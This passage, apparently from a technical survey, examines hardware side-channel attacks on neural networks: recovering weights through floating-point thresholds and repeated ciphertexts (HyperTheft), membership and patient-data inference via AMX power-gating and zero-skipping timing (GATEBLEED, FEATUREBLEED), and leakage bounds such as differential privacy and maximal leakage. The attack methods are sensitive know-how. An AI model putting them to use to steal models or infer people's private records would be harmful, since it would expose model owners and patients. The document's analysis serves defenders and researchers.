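The attacker needs three equations with different inputs to solve for the three unknowns. At least one equation has to use a different threshold, such as the point where the exponential becomes too small to store, because the attacker can't separate the weights from the bias if all three share a threshold.

The attack recovered all 1,100 weights and 100 biases in the first layer of a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. After some preliminary runs to find each weight's sign and rough size, about 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1%. With 55 runs, the results were accurate to more than five decimal places. Earlier attacks that used only the model's outputs needed about 100 queries per parameter, and those outputs had to include probabilities.

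Parameters in deeper layers are harder to recover. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can often calculate which input will send a chosen value to the second, but some values are impossible to produce. For example, the sigmoid function only outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so reaching a threshold of 88.7 in the next layer would require very large weights or very many neurons. The exponential has six other thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, but even these can be impossible to reach. Spielman and colleagues recovered only some of the deeper parameters, under specific conditions.

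Their attacker also knows the program's code and can feed arbitrary numbers into the network. Someone using a language model can normally choose only text, which was also an obstacle in *Kraken*. But language models use functions built on exponentials, and the team found activation functions with input-dependent memory access in many popular machine-learning libraries. Rewriting those functions so that every input takes the same path would stop this leak, a job Intel explicitly leaves to developers.

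### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

Unlike SGX, which protects a single program, AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine. A cloud customer can therefore run ordinary software without trusting the hypervisor, the provider's program that manages virtual machines on a server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before sending it to memory, but on many systems the hypervisor can still read the encrypted data, or ciphertext. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ciphertexts to build working copies of neural networks without breaking the encryption.

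The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. To store a value v at address a, the processor first calculates a mask m from the address, and then the ciphertext

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here P is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ (exclusive or) gives a 1 wherever the bits of two binary numbers differ. Including a fresh number in each write would stop the repetition, but the processor would need extra space and time to track those numbers.

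In a toy memory that stores numbers from 0 to 7, suppose P turns 0 through 7 into 5, 3, 6, 0, 7, 1, 4 and 2, respectively. At an address with a mask of 2, storing 0 gives 0 ⊕ 2 = 2, which P turns into 6, and 6 ⊕ 2 = 4. Storing 0 there again gives 4 again. At an address with a mask of 4, storing 0 gives 3, so comparisons are only useful within one address.

Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by a secret weight, subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, which changes negative results to 0. It receives inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and writes each result to the address with a mask of 2.

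| Secret weight | Values written | Ciphertexts | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | same, same |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 2 | same, changed |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 4, 2, 6 | changed, changed |
| 4 | 0, 3, 7 | 4, 1, 3 | changed, changed |

The observer can't decrypt the ciphertexts but can still identify a weight of 1 or 2. Weights of 3 and 4 look the same, so the leak is partial.

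### Why constant-time code did not help

The toy neuron can be constant-time and still leak. It can execute the same instructions and write to the same address in every row of the table, but constant-time execution doesn't hide whether a stored value has changed.

Cryptographers had already met this problem. *Zebrafix* (2025) gives the example of a constant-time swap, in which a program always writes two values back to memory, either in their original places or exchanged, depending on a secret bit. The addresses it writes to are the same either way, so they don't reveal the bit. But if the memory is encrypted deterministically and the values differ, the ciphertexts change when the program swaps them and stay the same when it doesn't, so an observer who can see the ciphertexts learns the bit.

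Yuan and colleagues found that neural networks frequently produce repeated ciphertexts, mainly because of activation functions. ReLU produces many zeros, and functions such as sigmoid squeeze a wide range of inputs into almost identical outputs. This makes the networks less safe than one might expect from how rarely floating-point calculations give exactly the same number twice. The repeats were frequent even though AMD encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so four neighbouring 32-bit numbers must all stay the same for a ciphertext to repeat.

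The weights are in memory before inference starts, so the program doesn't rewrite them. Only intermediate results leak, and these depend on many weights at once. The team therefore did not try to recover the exact weights. They trained a neural network, also called HyperTheft, that takes a log of which writes repeated and generates weights for a substitute model that does the same job as the victim.

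For a victim model that distinguishes two kinds of object in photographs, the team trained HyperTheft on 28 similar tasks involving other kinds of object. It then needed a log from only one run of the victim. On two-class tasks across several types of image, the substitute models were 77% to 97% accurate, and the victims were 90% to 98% accurate. A ten-class task needed logs from at least ten runs, one for each class. On that task, a simple substitute for one ResNet was 68% to 73% accurate, but a vote among 21 versions, all generated from the same logs, was 91% to 94% accurate.

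For most of the networks, the team simulated the logs because the tool for collecting them at that level of detail didn't yet work with the latest AMD firmware. They used a real collection tool on a larger vision model but assumed that everything except its attention layers was public. A log depends on the victim model's input as well as its weights, and HyperTheft learned to produce a substitute that recognises the class of that input. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from information about the input.

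HyperTheft compressed each log into 64 numbers, or 2,048 bits at 32 bits per number, before generating any weights. Everything else came from what it had learned on the attacker's own networks. A leakage limit of 2,048 bits per run therefore wouldn't have prevented these copies, even though that amount is negligible compared with a network's millions of weights.

### Hiding the ciphertext

AMD has since added ciphertext hiding. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, the memory controller on current processors can stop the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's ciphertext. A customer can require the feature before the virtual machine starts, and can check for it in the attestation report, which describes how the machine is set up. Older processors remain exposed, as do newer ones where the provider hasn't turned the feature on. Researchers still treat the problem as current.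 *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) describes a framework called SNPeek that can detect when a ciphertext changes on SEV-SNP and force a fault whenever the virtual machine requests a page.

Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), returns zeros when outside software tries to read protected memory, as Yuan and colleagues note. But the encryption is still deterministic, so someone who taps the connection between the processor and memory can see when encrypted values repeat. *CipherGuard* (2025) warns that this applies to any processor with deterministic memory encryption.

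Software can protect itself by making repeated values look different in memory, but this slows it down. *CipherGuard* reports that the most efficient version of an earlier tool, Cipherfix, slowed programs down by an average of 2.4 to 16.8 times. Neural networks may have a faster option, because small random errors in their intermediate results usually don't affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues suggested adding a little noise to each result before writing it to memory, but only as a proposal.

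### Confidential computing on GPUs

SEV-SNP, SGX and TDX are forms of confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. They protect processors and system memory. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. For the newer Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as encrypted on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. If so, a cloud provider can run the model but cannot read its weights directly.

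It is harder to say whether *HyperTheft*'s method would work on a GPU. The networks attacked in *HyperTheft* ran on ordinary processors, so the results don't show whether a GPU would be vulnerable. An attacker would need to observe the GPU's encrypted memory to some extent, and the encryption would have to produce repeated output when the data repeats. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, reports that Nvidia leaves many technical details undefined and keeps most of the relevant components closed.

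Encryption also doesn't hide most of the other signals. Anyone watching the network can still see the length and timing of encrypted messages. Dizani and colleagues argue that running a model in an SGX enclave wouldn't change the timing of AMX. There is little evidence of any kind for language models. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention patterns or stored context in confidential computing environments. The absence of published attacks is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

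### Large models and partial copies

Adnan Siraj Rakin researches attacks on neural networks at Binghamton University. In April 2026, he concluded in Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the professional group SIGARCH, that no existing side channel can recover the weights of large language models predictably and at scale. The published results support him. The most accurate software attack recovered 1,200 parameters with full control of the operating system, and *Kraken* fully recovered one weight from a model with a billion weights. It is less certain that his conclusion will hold in the future, because few researchers have tried to attack models this large.

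Rakin also argues that a thief may not need the exact weights. A copy that gives the same answers on the inputs the thief cares about is about as valuable, and coarse facts about the weights could make it easier to train such a copy on the victim's answers. His examples of these facts include how many weights are zero, how many bits each one uses, and which are positive or negative.

The best support for this comes from *HyperTheft*. To match a victim's 90% to 95% accuracy on photographs, a new model trained only on the victim's answers needed at least 80% as many queries as there were images in the victim's training set. A model that started from HyperTheft's weights needed about 15% as many queries as training images. The leak cut the number of queries by a factor of more than five without revealing any weight exactly. But these were small image networks, and HyperTheft supplied a complete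 set of starting weights, which helps much more than knowing how many weights are zero.

Coarse facts also vary enormously in how much information they contain. The proportion of zeros in a model, to the nearest percent, is about seven bits, while the signs of 70 billion weights are 70 billion bits. At the rate achieved by *THOR*, seven bits would leak in under six minutes, but the signs would take more than 100,000 years. The facts that leak quickly therefore narrow down the weights least, and Rakin leaves open how much they would help someone copy a large model.

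## Detecting training data from execution timing

Execution timing can reveal whether a record was in a model's training set. Training makes a model more confident on records it has already seen, and in some models, confidence affects whether an input takes an early exit or which expert processes it. That choice changes how long the hardware is busy, which an attacker can measure. The attack needs every one of these steps, so it doesn't work on a dense model without early exits, which does the same amount of work however confident it is.

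### Early exits and response times

In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) studied six networks that adjust their amount of computation to the input. The attack targeted another customer's image, not the training set. The attacker first sent their own labelled images to the model and trained a small neural network to predict the label from the response time. They then timed the model's encrypted replies to the customer, with whom they shared a local network.

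On photographs of skin moles, one of the six networks classified 23% of the images within a distinctive range of times. For those images, the attacker could tell benign moles from malignant ones with 95% accuracy, compared with 72% over all the images. Against three ordinary networks, which do the same computation for every image, the attack was 47% to 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The leak also depended heavily on what the attacker tried to infer. When the attacker tried to identify which of 20 categories a photograph belonged to, overall accuracy was only 5% to 7% on all six networks, compared with 5% for random guessing. *FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) confirms that not all such networks are vulnerable, but it also considers an attacker who can influence training, which could happen in federated learning, where many parties train one model together. A small leak in a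 network trained without an attacker's influence is therefore weak evidence of how much a network would leak if an attacker had helped to train it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, that training images tended to leave at earlier exits than new images in image networks with two to six exits. They could identify the exit from the running time with more than 99.9% accuracy after averaging ten measurements per image. For one network, knowing the exit raised the success rate of membership inference from 68% to 77%, where guessing gives 50%. The results were very similar whether the attacker inferred the exit from timing or knew it directly.

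Early exits also weakened the usual attacks. An attack based on the model's confidence scores succeeded 71% of the time on a standard network but only 54% on versions with early exits. Li and colleagues attribute this to less memorisation, because most inputs never reach the deep layers that memorise most. Adding early exits can therefore reduce leakage through the model's outputs while introducing leakage through timing.

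A year later, *The Adversarial Implications* (2023) used timing alone for dataset inference, which tests for a collection of training data instead of a single record. Timing attacks that reveal training data therefore predate GATEBLEED, by Kalyanapu and colleagues, which added an attacker who times neither the model nor its replies.

### Five wake-up delays

Power gating saves energy by cutting the power to idle parts of a chip, but restoring the power takes time. Intel's matrix unit, AMX, powers down in stages. Kalyanapu and colleagues timed one multiplication instruction after different idle periods and found five distinct delays. The instruction took about 50 cycles when the unit was fully powered, then 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 as the idle period grew. The longest delay is about 10 microseconds.

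To find the cause, the team varied one factor at a time. The stages remained when they turned off the processor's automatic speed boost, switched operating systems, multiplied different numbers, and varied the power limit from 126 to 454 watts. Fixing the clock frequency changed the size of the gaps but didn't remove them, and a gap of 9,000 cycles remained at 800 MHz. Power measurements gave more direct evidence, showing that the processor's consumption fell in steps from 142.08 to 138.49 watts as AMX went from fully powered to fully off. Intel confirmed the findings.

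These tests also show that a fixed clock frequency doesn't stop this attack, although it blocks timing attacks that depend on the processor changing speed. The team saw the same delays when AMX ran inside one of Intel's SGX enclaves, so these enclaves don't stop it either.

The attacker needs permission to send queries to the model and to run an ordinary program on the same processor core. After the attacker submits a candidate record, the operating system alternates between running the model and the attacker's program on that core. Each time the attacker's program runs, it times one AMX instruction, which is fast if the model has just used the AMX unit. The proportion of fast results therefore shows how long the model spent multiplying matrices, and the attacker doesn't need to see the model's output.

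### Identifying the expert

For the first test, the team built a language model with two experts and trained it on 784 English sentences. Both experts had the same width, but the larger one had 24 layers and the smaller one had between 10 and 22. The larger expert keeps AMX busy for longer, so it produces more fast results. How well the attack distinguished the experts depended on their difference in depth.

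| Difference in layers | 8 or more | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 46% |

At a difference of two layers, the attack did no better than chance. This limits how far the 100% figure applies, because the team deliberately made the experts unequal. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite research proposals for experts of different sizes and say their design follows Mixtral, a published language model. But Mixtral's experts are all the same size, and it chooses among them separately at every layer. Measuring how long AMX stays busy would therefore reveal little about which expert had run.

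The team also searched popular machine-learning libraries for code in which a private value determines whether a matrix multiplication runs. They found more than a dozen examples and built attacks for some of them. Kalyanapu and colleagues caution in their 2026 revision that such code is necessary for an attack but doesn't guarantee success.

### Why idle padding failed

The second test used a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and stops after two layers if it is confident enough. The known defence against timing such a network is to pad the shorter path with dummy instructions until both paths take equally long, according to the team's conference slides, *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026). The team tested the attack with this padding in place.

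Suppose each layer takes one unit of time. A full run uses AMX for six units. A run that exits early uses it for two, and then the processor executes no-op instructions for the remaining four. Both runs take six units, so a remote client who times the reply can't tell them apart. But AMX is idle during the no-op instructions and starts to power down. When the attacker's program next runs, its AMX instruction therefore takes longer after an early exit than after a full run.

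The attack identified the path correctly in 99.72% of 20,000 trials. It recognised 99.99% of early exits and mistook 0.54% of full runs for early exits. Accuracy fell when the early exit skipped fewer layers. The AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random early exit and a random full run in the right order, was 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers and 0.85 when it skipped two.

Padding failed because it made the total time equal but left the use of AMX unequal. Padding with real matrix multiplications would keep the unit powered, but it would give up much of the saving from early exits. Even then, the defender would have equalised only the resource that this attack measures, and another shared part of the processor might still end up in a different state after the two paths.

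Detecting an early exit is also easier than detecting a training record, because a neatly written digit can exit early whether or not the network was trained on it. Both accounts of GATEBLEED give 99% for membership inference on the digit network, but the detailed results describe only the test of early exits.

### The membership test

The third test, in the 2025 paper, did measure membership. Its target was a 24-layer language model that stops after layer 12 if its confidence is high. The attack recognised 78% of the sentences from the training set and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 81%.

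The paper also reports that timing revealed this model's exits with 100% accuracy, so the attack's errors must come from the imperfect relationship between membership and confidence. If the attacker saw every exit correctly, about 78% of training sentences and 16% of other sentences took an early exit. Repeating a query wouldn't correct these errors, because the same sentence would take the same exit each time.

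The two accounts differ on the model. Kalyanapu and colleagues attribute the 81% result to the two-expert model in the 2026 version, and say that training sentences went disproportionately to the smaller expert. They also call the target a billion-parameter language model, but the dimensions in the 2025 paper give far fewer parameters, with about 9 million weights in the 24 layers plus a table of word vectors.

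The model's size matters because it has 9 million weights for only 784 training sentences, or about 12,000 weights per sentence, so it can easily memorise the sentences. Large language models train on far more text and usually see most of it only a few times. Their confidence probably differs much less between seen and unseen text, which would weaken the attack however well the attacker can measure time.

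The 2026 account describes both the 81% for membership and the 100% for expert choice as upper bounds for the team's routing rule and noise level. The figures suggest that the same attack would do worse in less favourable conditions, but a defender can't treat them as limits on every attack, since a cleverer one might do better. In NC State's October 2025 press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, a member of the team calls the work a proof of concept.

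The attacker must also share a core with the victim, which a provider can prevent by giving each customer separate cores. Large models run mostly on GPUs, and the 2026 account does not establish whether other accelerators have a similar channel. However, power gating is likely to spread. The account cites a 2025 proposal that would use it to cut the power use of AI accelerators by up to 32.8%.

A remote client can sometimes see a related signal in the language model's total running time, which without padding differed by about 500,000 cycles (a quarter of a millisecond at 2 GHz) between training sentences and others. The team also combined AMX with Spectre, an attack that makes a processor use secret data during speculative execution. The processor powered up AMX only if a chosen bit in the server's memory was 1, and a client one network hop away timed a second request to see whether AMX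 was on. This attack leaked about 0.07 bits per second, which is far too slow to copy a large model, and it works only if the server program is already vulnerable to Spectre.

### What a positive result is worth

The 81% figure applies to equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, an attacker with many candidates may expect only a few to be in the training set. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The attack flags 78 of them, along with 1,584 (16%) of the 9,900 non-members, so only 78 of the 1,662 positive results are correct, or about 5%.

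Kalyanapu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 16%. If the candidates included equal numbers of training members and non-members, those rates would give a precision of 83%, but they report 89%. Their overall accuracy does fit equal numbers. For the precision to reach 89%, about 62% of the candidates would have to be members.

A positive result multiplies the odds that a record was in the training set by 78/16, or about 4.9. This is useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that the record was included, but not to someone testing records without such a reason. It is also poor evidence in a dispute over a single document.

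Testing a whole collection is much more powerful than testing one article. Suppose a publisher has 50 articles and believes that a company trained on either all of them or none. The attack should flag about 39 if the company trained on them and 8 if it did not. If errors on different articles are independent, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. The publisher would still need to know how often the model exits early on similar articles it was not trained on, since simple prose might lead to confident predictions anyway. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits, which often concern collections, as one reason membership matters.

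### Differentially private training

One possible defence is to limit how much any single record affects the trained model. Differential privacy is the standard way to guarantee this. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise. Kalyanapu and colleagues list this defence among those that no longer apply. They argue that it limits a record's influence on the model's output, whereas GATEBLEED doesn't use the output.

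This misreads what the guarantee covers. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let M(D) be the weights that result from training on D. Because training is random, the same data can produce different weights. The training method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible weights,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is the strength of the guarantee (smaller is stronger), and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The "output" in this definition is the complete set of weights, not the answers the model later gives.

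The guarantee extends to anything computed from the weights. When an attacker times AMX, the result depends on the weights, the query and random conditions on the machine. Fix the query and those conditions, and let S be all the weights for which the attacker would conclude "member". The inequality holds for that S, and it still holds after averaging over the random conditions. So

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

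This limits every membership test, whether the attacker uses the model's answers, AMX, radiation or an undiscovered channel. The next table applies the limit to GATEBLEED's false positive rate of 16%, with δ small enough to ignore. For the larger values of ε, swapping D and D′ gives the tighter limit.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

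If members and non-members came from the same source, a guarantee of ε = 1 would rule out GATEBLEED's 78% result, but ε = 2 would allow it. The threshold is about 1.6. At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, though the noise added during training might still weaken a real attack. Neither account of GATEBLEED reports a test on a model trained with such noise. The objection would be correct for a system that adds noise only to the model's answers, because the timing would then depend on weights trained without it.

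The proof also requires that training records affect the running system only through the private training procedure. If engineers use the same records to choose the confidence threshold for early exits, that choice needs protection too. The guarantee is weaker for repeated data, since ten copies of a record multiply ε by ten. The guarantee doesn't cover the weights, so an attacker could learn all of them without violating it.

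Even so, this does bound leakage through unlisted channels, at least for one kind of secret. It isn't a non-learned defence, because the developer has to retrain the model, which usually lowers its accuracy. It also doesn't protect a record that the model first reads after training.

### Records fetched at inference time

Many services look up private data when a query arrives. A hospital system might receive only a patient number, fetch the patient's history from a database, and return a recommendation without showing the history. In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the fetched data from the response time.

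The attack relies on hardware that handles zeros faster, the effect that *THOR* used to find zero weights. Different patient histories produce different numbers of zeros inside the network, partly because of ReLU. In one comparison, patients with one surgical code produced 4% more zeros than patients with another, and the model answered faster for the group with more zeros. The attacker sends queries for people whose data they already know, trains a classifier on the response times, and then queries the target. They don't need to share a machine with the model.

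On hospital records with ten types of surgery, the classifier was right 61% of the time when the model ran on Intel's AMX and 70% of the time on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 24% for blood vessel surgery to 99% for caesarean sections. On medical images with 11 classes, average accuracy was only 25%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of timing. The classifier also received the model's answer and the patient's non-sensitive details, and Asher and colleagues compared it with random guessing rather than with the same classifier without response times. Details such as age could make some operations fairly easy to guess even without timing data. The measured timing differences, often 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, are better evidence that the hardware leaks information.

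*FEATUREBLEED* sometimes describes the fetched records as training data, but the attack doesn't test whether a record was in the training set. It would work equally well on a patient who first visited the hospital after training had finished. Deleting a patient's record from the database would end this leak immediately, whereas removing the influence of a training record generally means changing the model. Differentially private training doesn't help here because the fetched record doesn't affect the running time through the weights.

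The attacker in *FEATUREBLEED* sees only the arrival times of replies, so Asher and colleagues propose holding every reply until the longest possible running time has passed. On the hospital records, this slowed the service by an average of 7.24% across three types of hardware. Turning off the shortcut for zeros would have doubled the running time.

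## What it means to bound leakage through unlisted channels

Holding every reply until the longest possible running time has passed hides timing differences from a remote client, but most defences leave some variation. The defender then needs an upper bound on how much any observer could learn from the remaining variation, including through channels nobody has found. The guarantee this bound provides depends on the unit used to measure leakage.

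### Measuring leakage in bits

Let X be the secret and Y what the observer sees, such as a response time. Write p(x) for the probability of secret x before the observation, p(y|x) for the probability of seeing y when the secret is x, and p(y) for the overall probability of seeing y. The most familiar measure is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) × p(y|x) × log₂[p(y|x) / p(y)]

The sum covers every combination of x and y. The result is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty, in bits. It depends on p(x), which the defender often doesn't know. Channel capacity avoids this problem by taking the worst case:

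C = the largest value of I(X;Y) for any choice of p(x)

Capacity promises that no sender, however clever, can reliably convey more than C bits per use of the channel.

Both measures are averages, so a low value can hide a substantial chance that the whole secret leaks. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat Geoffrey Smith's example of two devices that leak information about a random 256-bit key. The first always reveals the first 33 bits. The second reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise reveals only that they aren't all zero. The mutual information is 33 bits for the first device and about 32.2 for the second, so the second looks slightly safer, even though it sometimes reveals the whole key and the first always leaves 2²²³ possibilities.

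Issa and colleagues propose a different measure, maximal leakage:

L = log₂ Σ max p(y|x)

For each outcome y, take the secret that makes y most likely and write down that probability. Add these up over all outcomes and take the logarithm. The promise concerns guessing:

chance of a correct guess after observing ≤ 2^L × chance before observing

This holds for any fact that depends on X, such as one weight, the number of zeros or whether a record was in the training set. It also holds if the thief decides what to guess only after seeing Y. In Smith's example, maximal leakage is 33 bits for the first device and 253 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as leaking more. For the second device, multiplying the original chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by 2²⁵³ gives exactly one in eight.

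Capacity can also understate how much a side channel helps an attacker. Suppose a signal reports one secret bit correctly 60% of the time. Its capacity is only 0.03 bit, because a sender would have to repeat each message many times to send it reliably. But one observation raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, so the maximal leakage is 0.26 bit. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* reports that mutual information and capacity typically underestimated the attacker's advantage in its experiments, which included the timing of RSA decryption.

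Mutual information is at most capacity, which is at most maximal leakage. The capacity of a covert channel therefore caps the average information in the corresponding side channel, but not the improvement in a thief's guess. Cryptographers had already bounded leakage in terms of guesses. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) bounds how much timing can help an attacker guess a key in one attempt.

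### Counting outcomes

The defender would need to know every p(y|x) to calculate these measures exactly, and for an unlisted channel nobody knows them. Fortunately, there is a bound that doesn't use them. If the observer can tell only k outcomes apart, the sum in the formula for L has k terms. Each term is a probability, so it is at most 1, and therefore

L ≤ log₂(k)

The same result follows from listing the thief's guesses. Before observing anything, the thief can write down the best guess for each of the k possible outcomes. The observation then only selects one guess from the list. That guess can be right only if at least one guess on the list is right, and the chance of that is at most k times the chance that the best single guess is right.

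An observer who can distinguish k outcomes learns at most log₂ k bits, whether caches, voltages, clock speeds or something else caused the differences. Seeing only whether a reply was "fast" or "slow" therefore reveals at most one bit, and distinguishing 1,000 response times reveals at most about ten. No later analysis of the observation can extract more. The hard part is justifying k, since an observer with a better clock or a second source of data may distinguish more outcomes than the defender counted.

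### How observations add up

An attacker who makes n observations, each with k possible outcomes, sees one of at most kⁿ sequences and so learns at most n × log₂(k) bits. This bound holds even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, because those results determine the next choice.

Limits that come from noise need more care. Issa and colleagues prove that the maximal leakage of two observations is at most the sum of their separate leakages if the observations are independent once the secret is fixed. In practice, this means the noise in one observation must be independent of the noise in the other.

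Suppose a chip hides a secret bit by storing two bits in its place. The first, r, is random, and the second is r if the secret is 0 and the opposite of r if the secret is 1. Each stored bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing. But an observer who sees both can compare them and learn the secret. Adding the separate leakages therefore gives zero, when the two bits together leak one bit. Counting outcomes avoids this underestimate, because two observations with two outcomes each have four combined outcomes and so can leak at most two bits.

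A fractional limit per query therefore has to hold given everything the attacker has already seen. If it does, the sum of the limits is an upper bound on the total leakage. Repeated observations often leak much less than that, as with repeated GATEBLEED queries about the same sentence.

### What a limit buys for different secrets

The membership test by Kalyanapu and colleagues, which flagged 78% of training sentences and 16% of others, shows how the measures work on a real attack. The test has two outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit per record. To calculate the mutual information, write the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability q as

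H(q) = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

If half the candidates are members, the test flags 47% of all candidates. The uncertainty about whether it will flag a candidate is H(0.47), or 0.997 bit. Knowing whether the candidate is a member reduces this to the average of H(0.78) and H(0.16), or 0.697 bit. The difference, about 0.30 bit per record, is the information that the flag and membership share.

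The maximal leakage is larger than the mutual information. The probability of "flagged" is highest for members, at 0.78, and the probability of "not flagged" is highest for non-members, at 0.84. These add up to 1.62, so the maximal leakage is log₂(1.62), or about 0.70 bit. At even odds, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 81%, which matches the accuracy of the attack. If only 1% of the candidates are members, the mutual information falls to about 0.013 bit, but the maximal leakage stays the same because it doesn't depend on the odds.

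Suppose a defender can guarantee at most 0.01 bit of maximal leakage per query, and the service answers a million queries a day. An attacker who observes every query gets at most 10,000 bits a day. The table assumes 16-bit weights whose values the attacker can't predict. It covers two adapter sizes, based on the earlier example of adjusting one or sixteen 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

| Secret | Size in bits | Shortest time to leak at 10,000 bits a day |
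|---|---|---|
| Membership of one record | 1 | 9 seconds |
| Adapter with 65,536 weights | about 1 million | 105 days |
| Adapter with 1,048,576 weights | about 16.8 million | 4.6 years |
| Model with 1 billion weights | 16 billion | about 4,400 years |

The same guarantee is excellent for the whole model, doubtful for an adapter that stays in service for a few years, and poor for membership. Even the last row may overstate the time needed, because all the times for weights would fall to a quarter if four bits per weight were enough for a usable copy. *HyperTheft* built a substitute network from 2,048 bits, which would take about five hours to leak at this rate.

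The number of records the attacker could test depends on the form of the leak. Suppose that 0.7% of queries reveal outright whether a record was in the training set, and the rest reveal nothing. The maximal leakage is then about 0.01 bit per query, and an attacker making a million queries a day would learn the membership status of about 7,000 records each day.

Another leak with the same maximal leakage might give an answer to every query but be right only 50.35% of the time. If the errors are independent, the attacker would need about 16,000 queries per record to reach 81% accuracy, and could test only about 60 records a day. A defender who knows only the limit has to plan for the more damaging kind of leak.

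### Failed attacks and clean tests

A bound on leakage must hold for every observer of a stated kind, so a failed attack is not enough to establish one. The attack tests only one method, with particular equipment and a limited number of traces. On the Jetson Nano, someone who stopped after a million traces could have reported that a weight was safe when 20 million traces would have recovered it.

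Timing researchers have their own leakage test, based on a channel matrix. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes a typical test on an open-source processor. A sender program picks a random secret number and writes to that many lines of the cache. A spy program then measures how long it takes to read its own data back. After a million repetitions, the team calculated how often each time occurred for each secret, which gives the channel matrix.

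The channel matrix has a column for each secret and a row for each time, and each cell holds p(time | secret). If the secret has no effect on the time, all the columns look alike. The matrix for the unprotected processor showed a clear diagonal, so a reading of 85,000 cycles indicated a secret between 170 and 180. The mutual information was about 1.6 bits per attempt. If the two programs took turns in one-millisecond slices, a 256-bit key would leak in under a third of a second.

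With a finite number of measurements, the calculated mutual information, M, is almost never exactly zero, even when there is no channel. The team therefore paired secrets and times at random to destroy any real relationship, then recalculated the mutual information. They did this 1,000 times and used the upper end of the 95% range as a threshold, M₀. If the original M is above M₀, they conclude that there is a channel. Otherwise, they call the result consistent with no channel. *fence.t.s* (2024) applies the same test to a more complicated processor that executes instructions out of order.

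A pass may prove little. In one test of a protected processor, on the table used to predict where a program's jumps will go, M was 0.138 bit and M₀ was 0.162 bit, which counts as a pass. But a real leak well above 0.01 bit per observation could go undetected in noise of that size, so the result couldn't support the guarantee in the earlier example.

The sender also used a simple code, in which only the total reading time carried the secret. *Systematic Prevention* notes that timing each memory access individually could extract more. M measures what one sender and one spy achieved, so apart from measurement error, it is a lower bound on the channel's capacity.

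More measurements would lower the noise, but this approach can't reach a whole model. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows at least in proportion to

|Y| / (θ × log|Y|)

where |Y| is the number of possible observations and θ is the probability of the rarest secret. For one 16-bit weight with equally likely values and 1,000 distinguishable times, that is on the order of 10 million samples. For a billion such weights, θ would be 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion. A bound for the model has to come from an argument about how the system works, with measurements as a check on its premises.

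### Why nobody has a complete list

The simplest approach, bounding each known channel and adding up the results, does not bound total leakage because there is no way to know that the list of channels is complete.

Undocumented hardware is part of the problem. Kalyanapu and colleagues reported AMX's hidden power states to Intel over the year from May 2023, and the computer maker Lenovo released firmware against the most serious variants in June 2024. Their survey of earlier attacks includes caches, address-translation tables, prefetchers, execution ports, scheduler queues and several internal buffers. Such a list contains only the channels people have found, so its length is better evidence of how hard they have looked than of how many channels remain.

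Features can also leak in combination. *THOR* measured a clear effect of zeros in AMX only when the unit had recently been idle, so a team that kept AMX busy during its tests might have missed it. A processor with 50 optimisations has 1,225 pairs to check, not counting larger groups. Publishing the design helps, but channels can still be missed. The *Systematic Prevention* team had the full circuit design of their processor, and some channels stayed open after they reset the parts they had identified by hand.

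New sensors can turn a harmless effect into a channel. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite Platypus, an attack that used software-readable power meters to extract secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves. They also cite Hertzbleed, which needed no meter because differences in power changed the processor's speed. A list of channels therefore depends on the attacker's instruments as well as the processor, and it can go out of date even if the hardware doesn't change.

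### Leakage contracts

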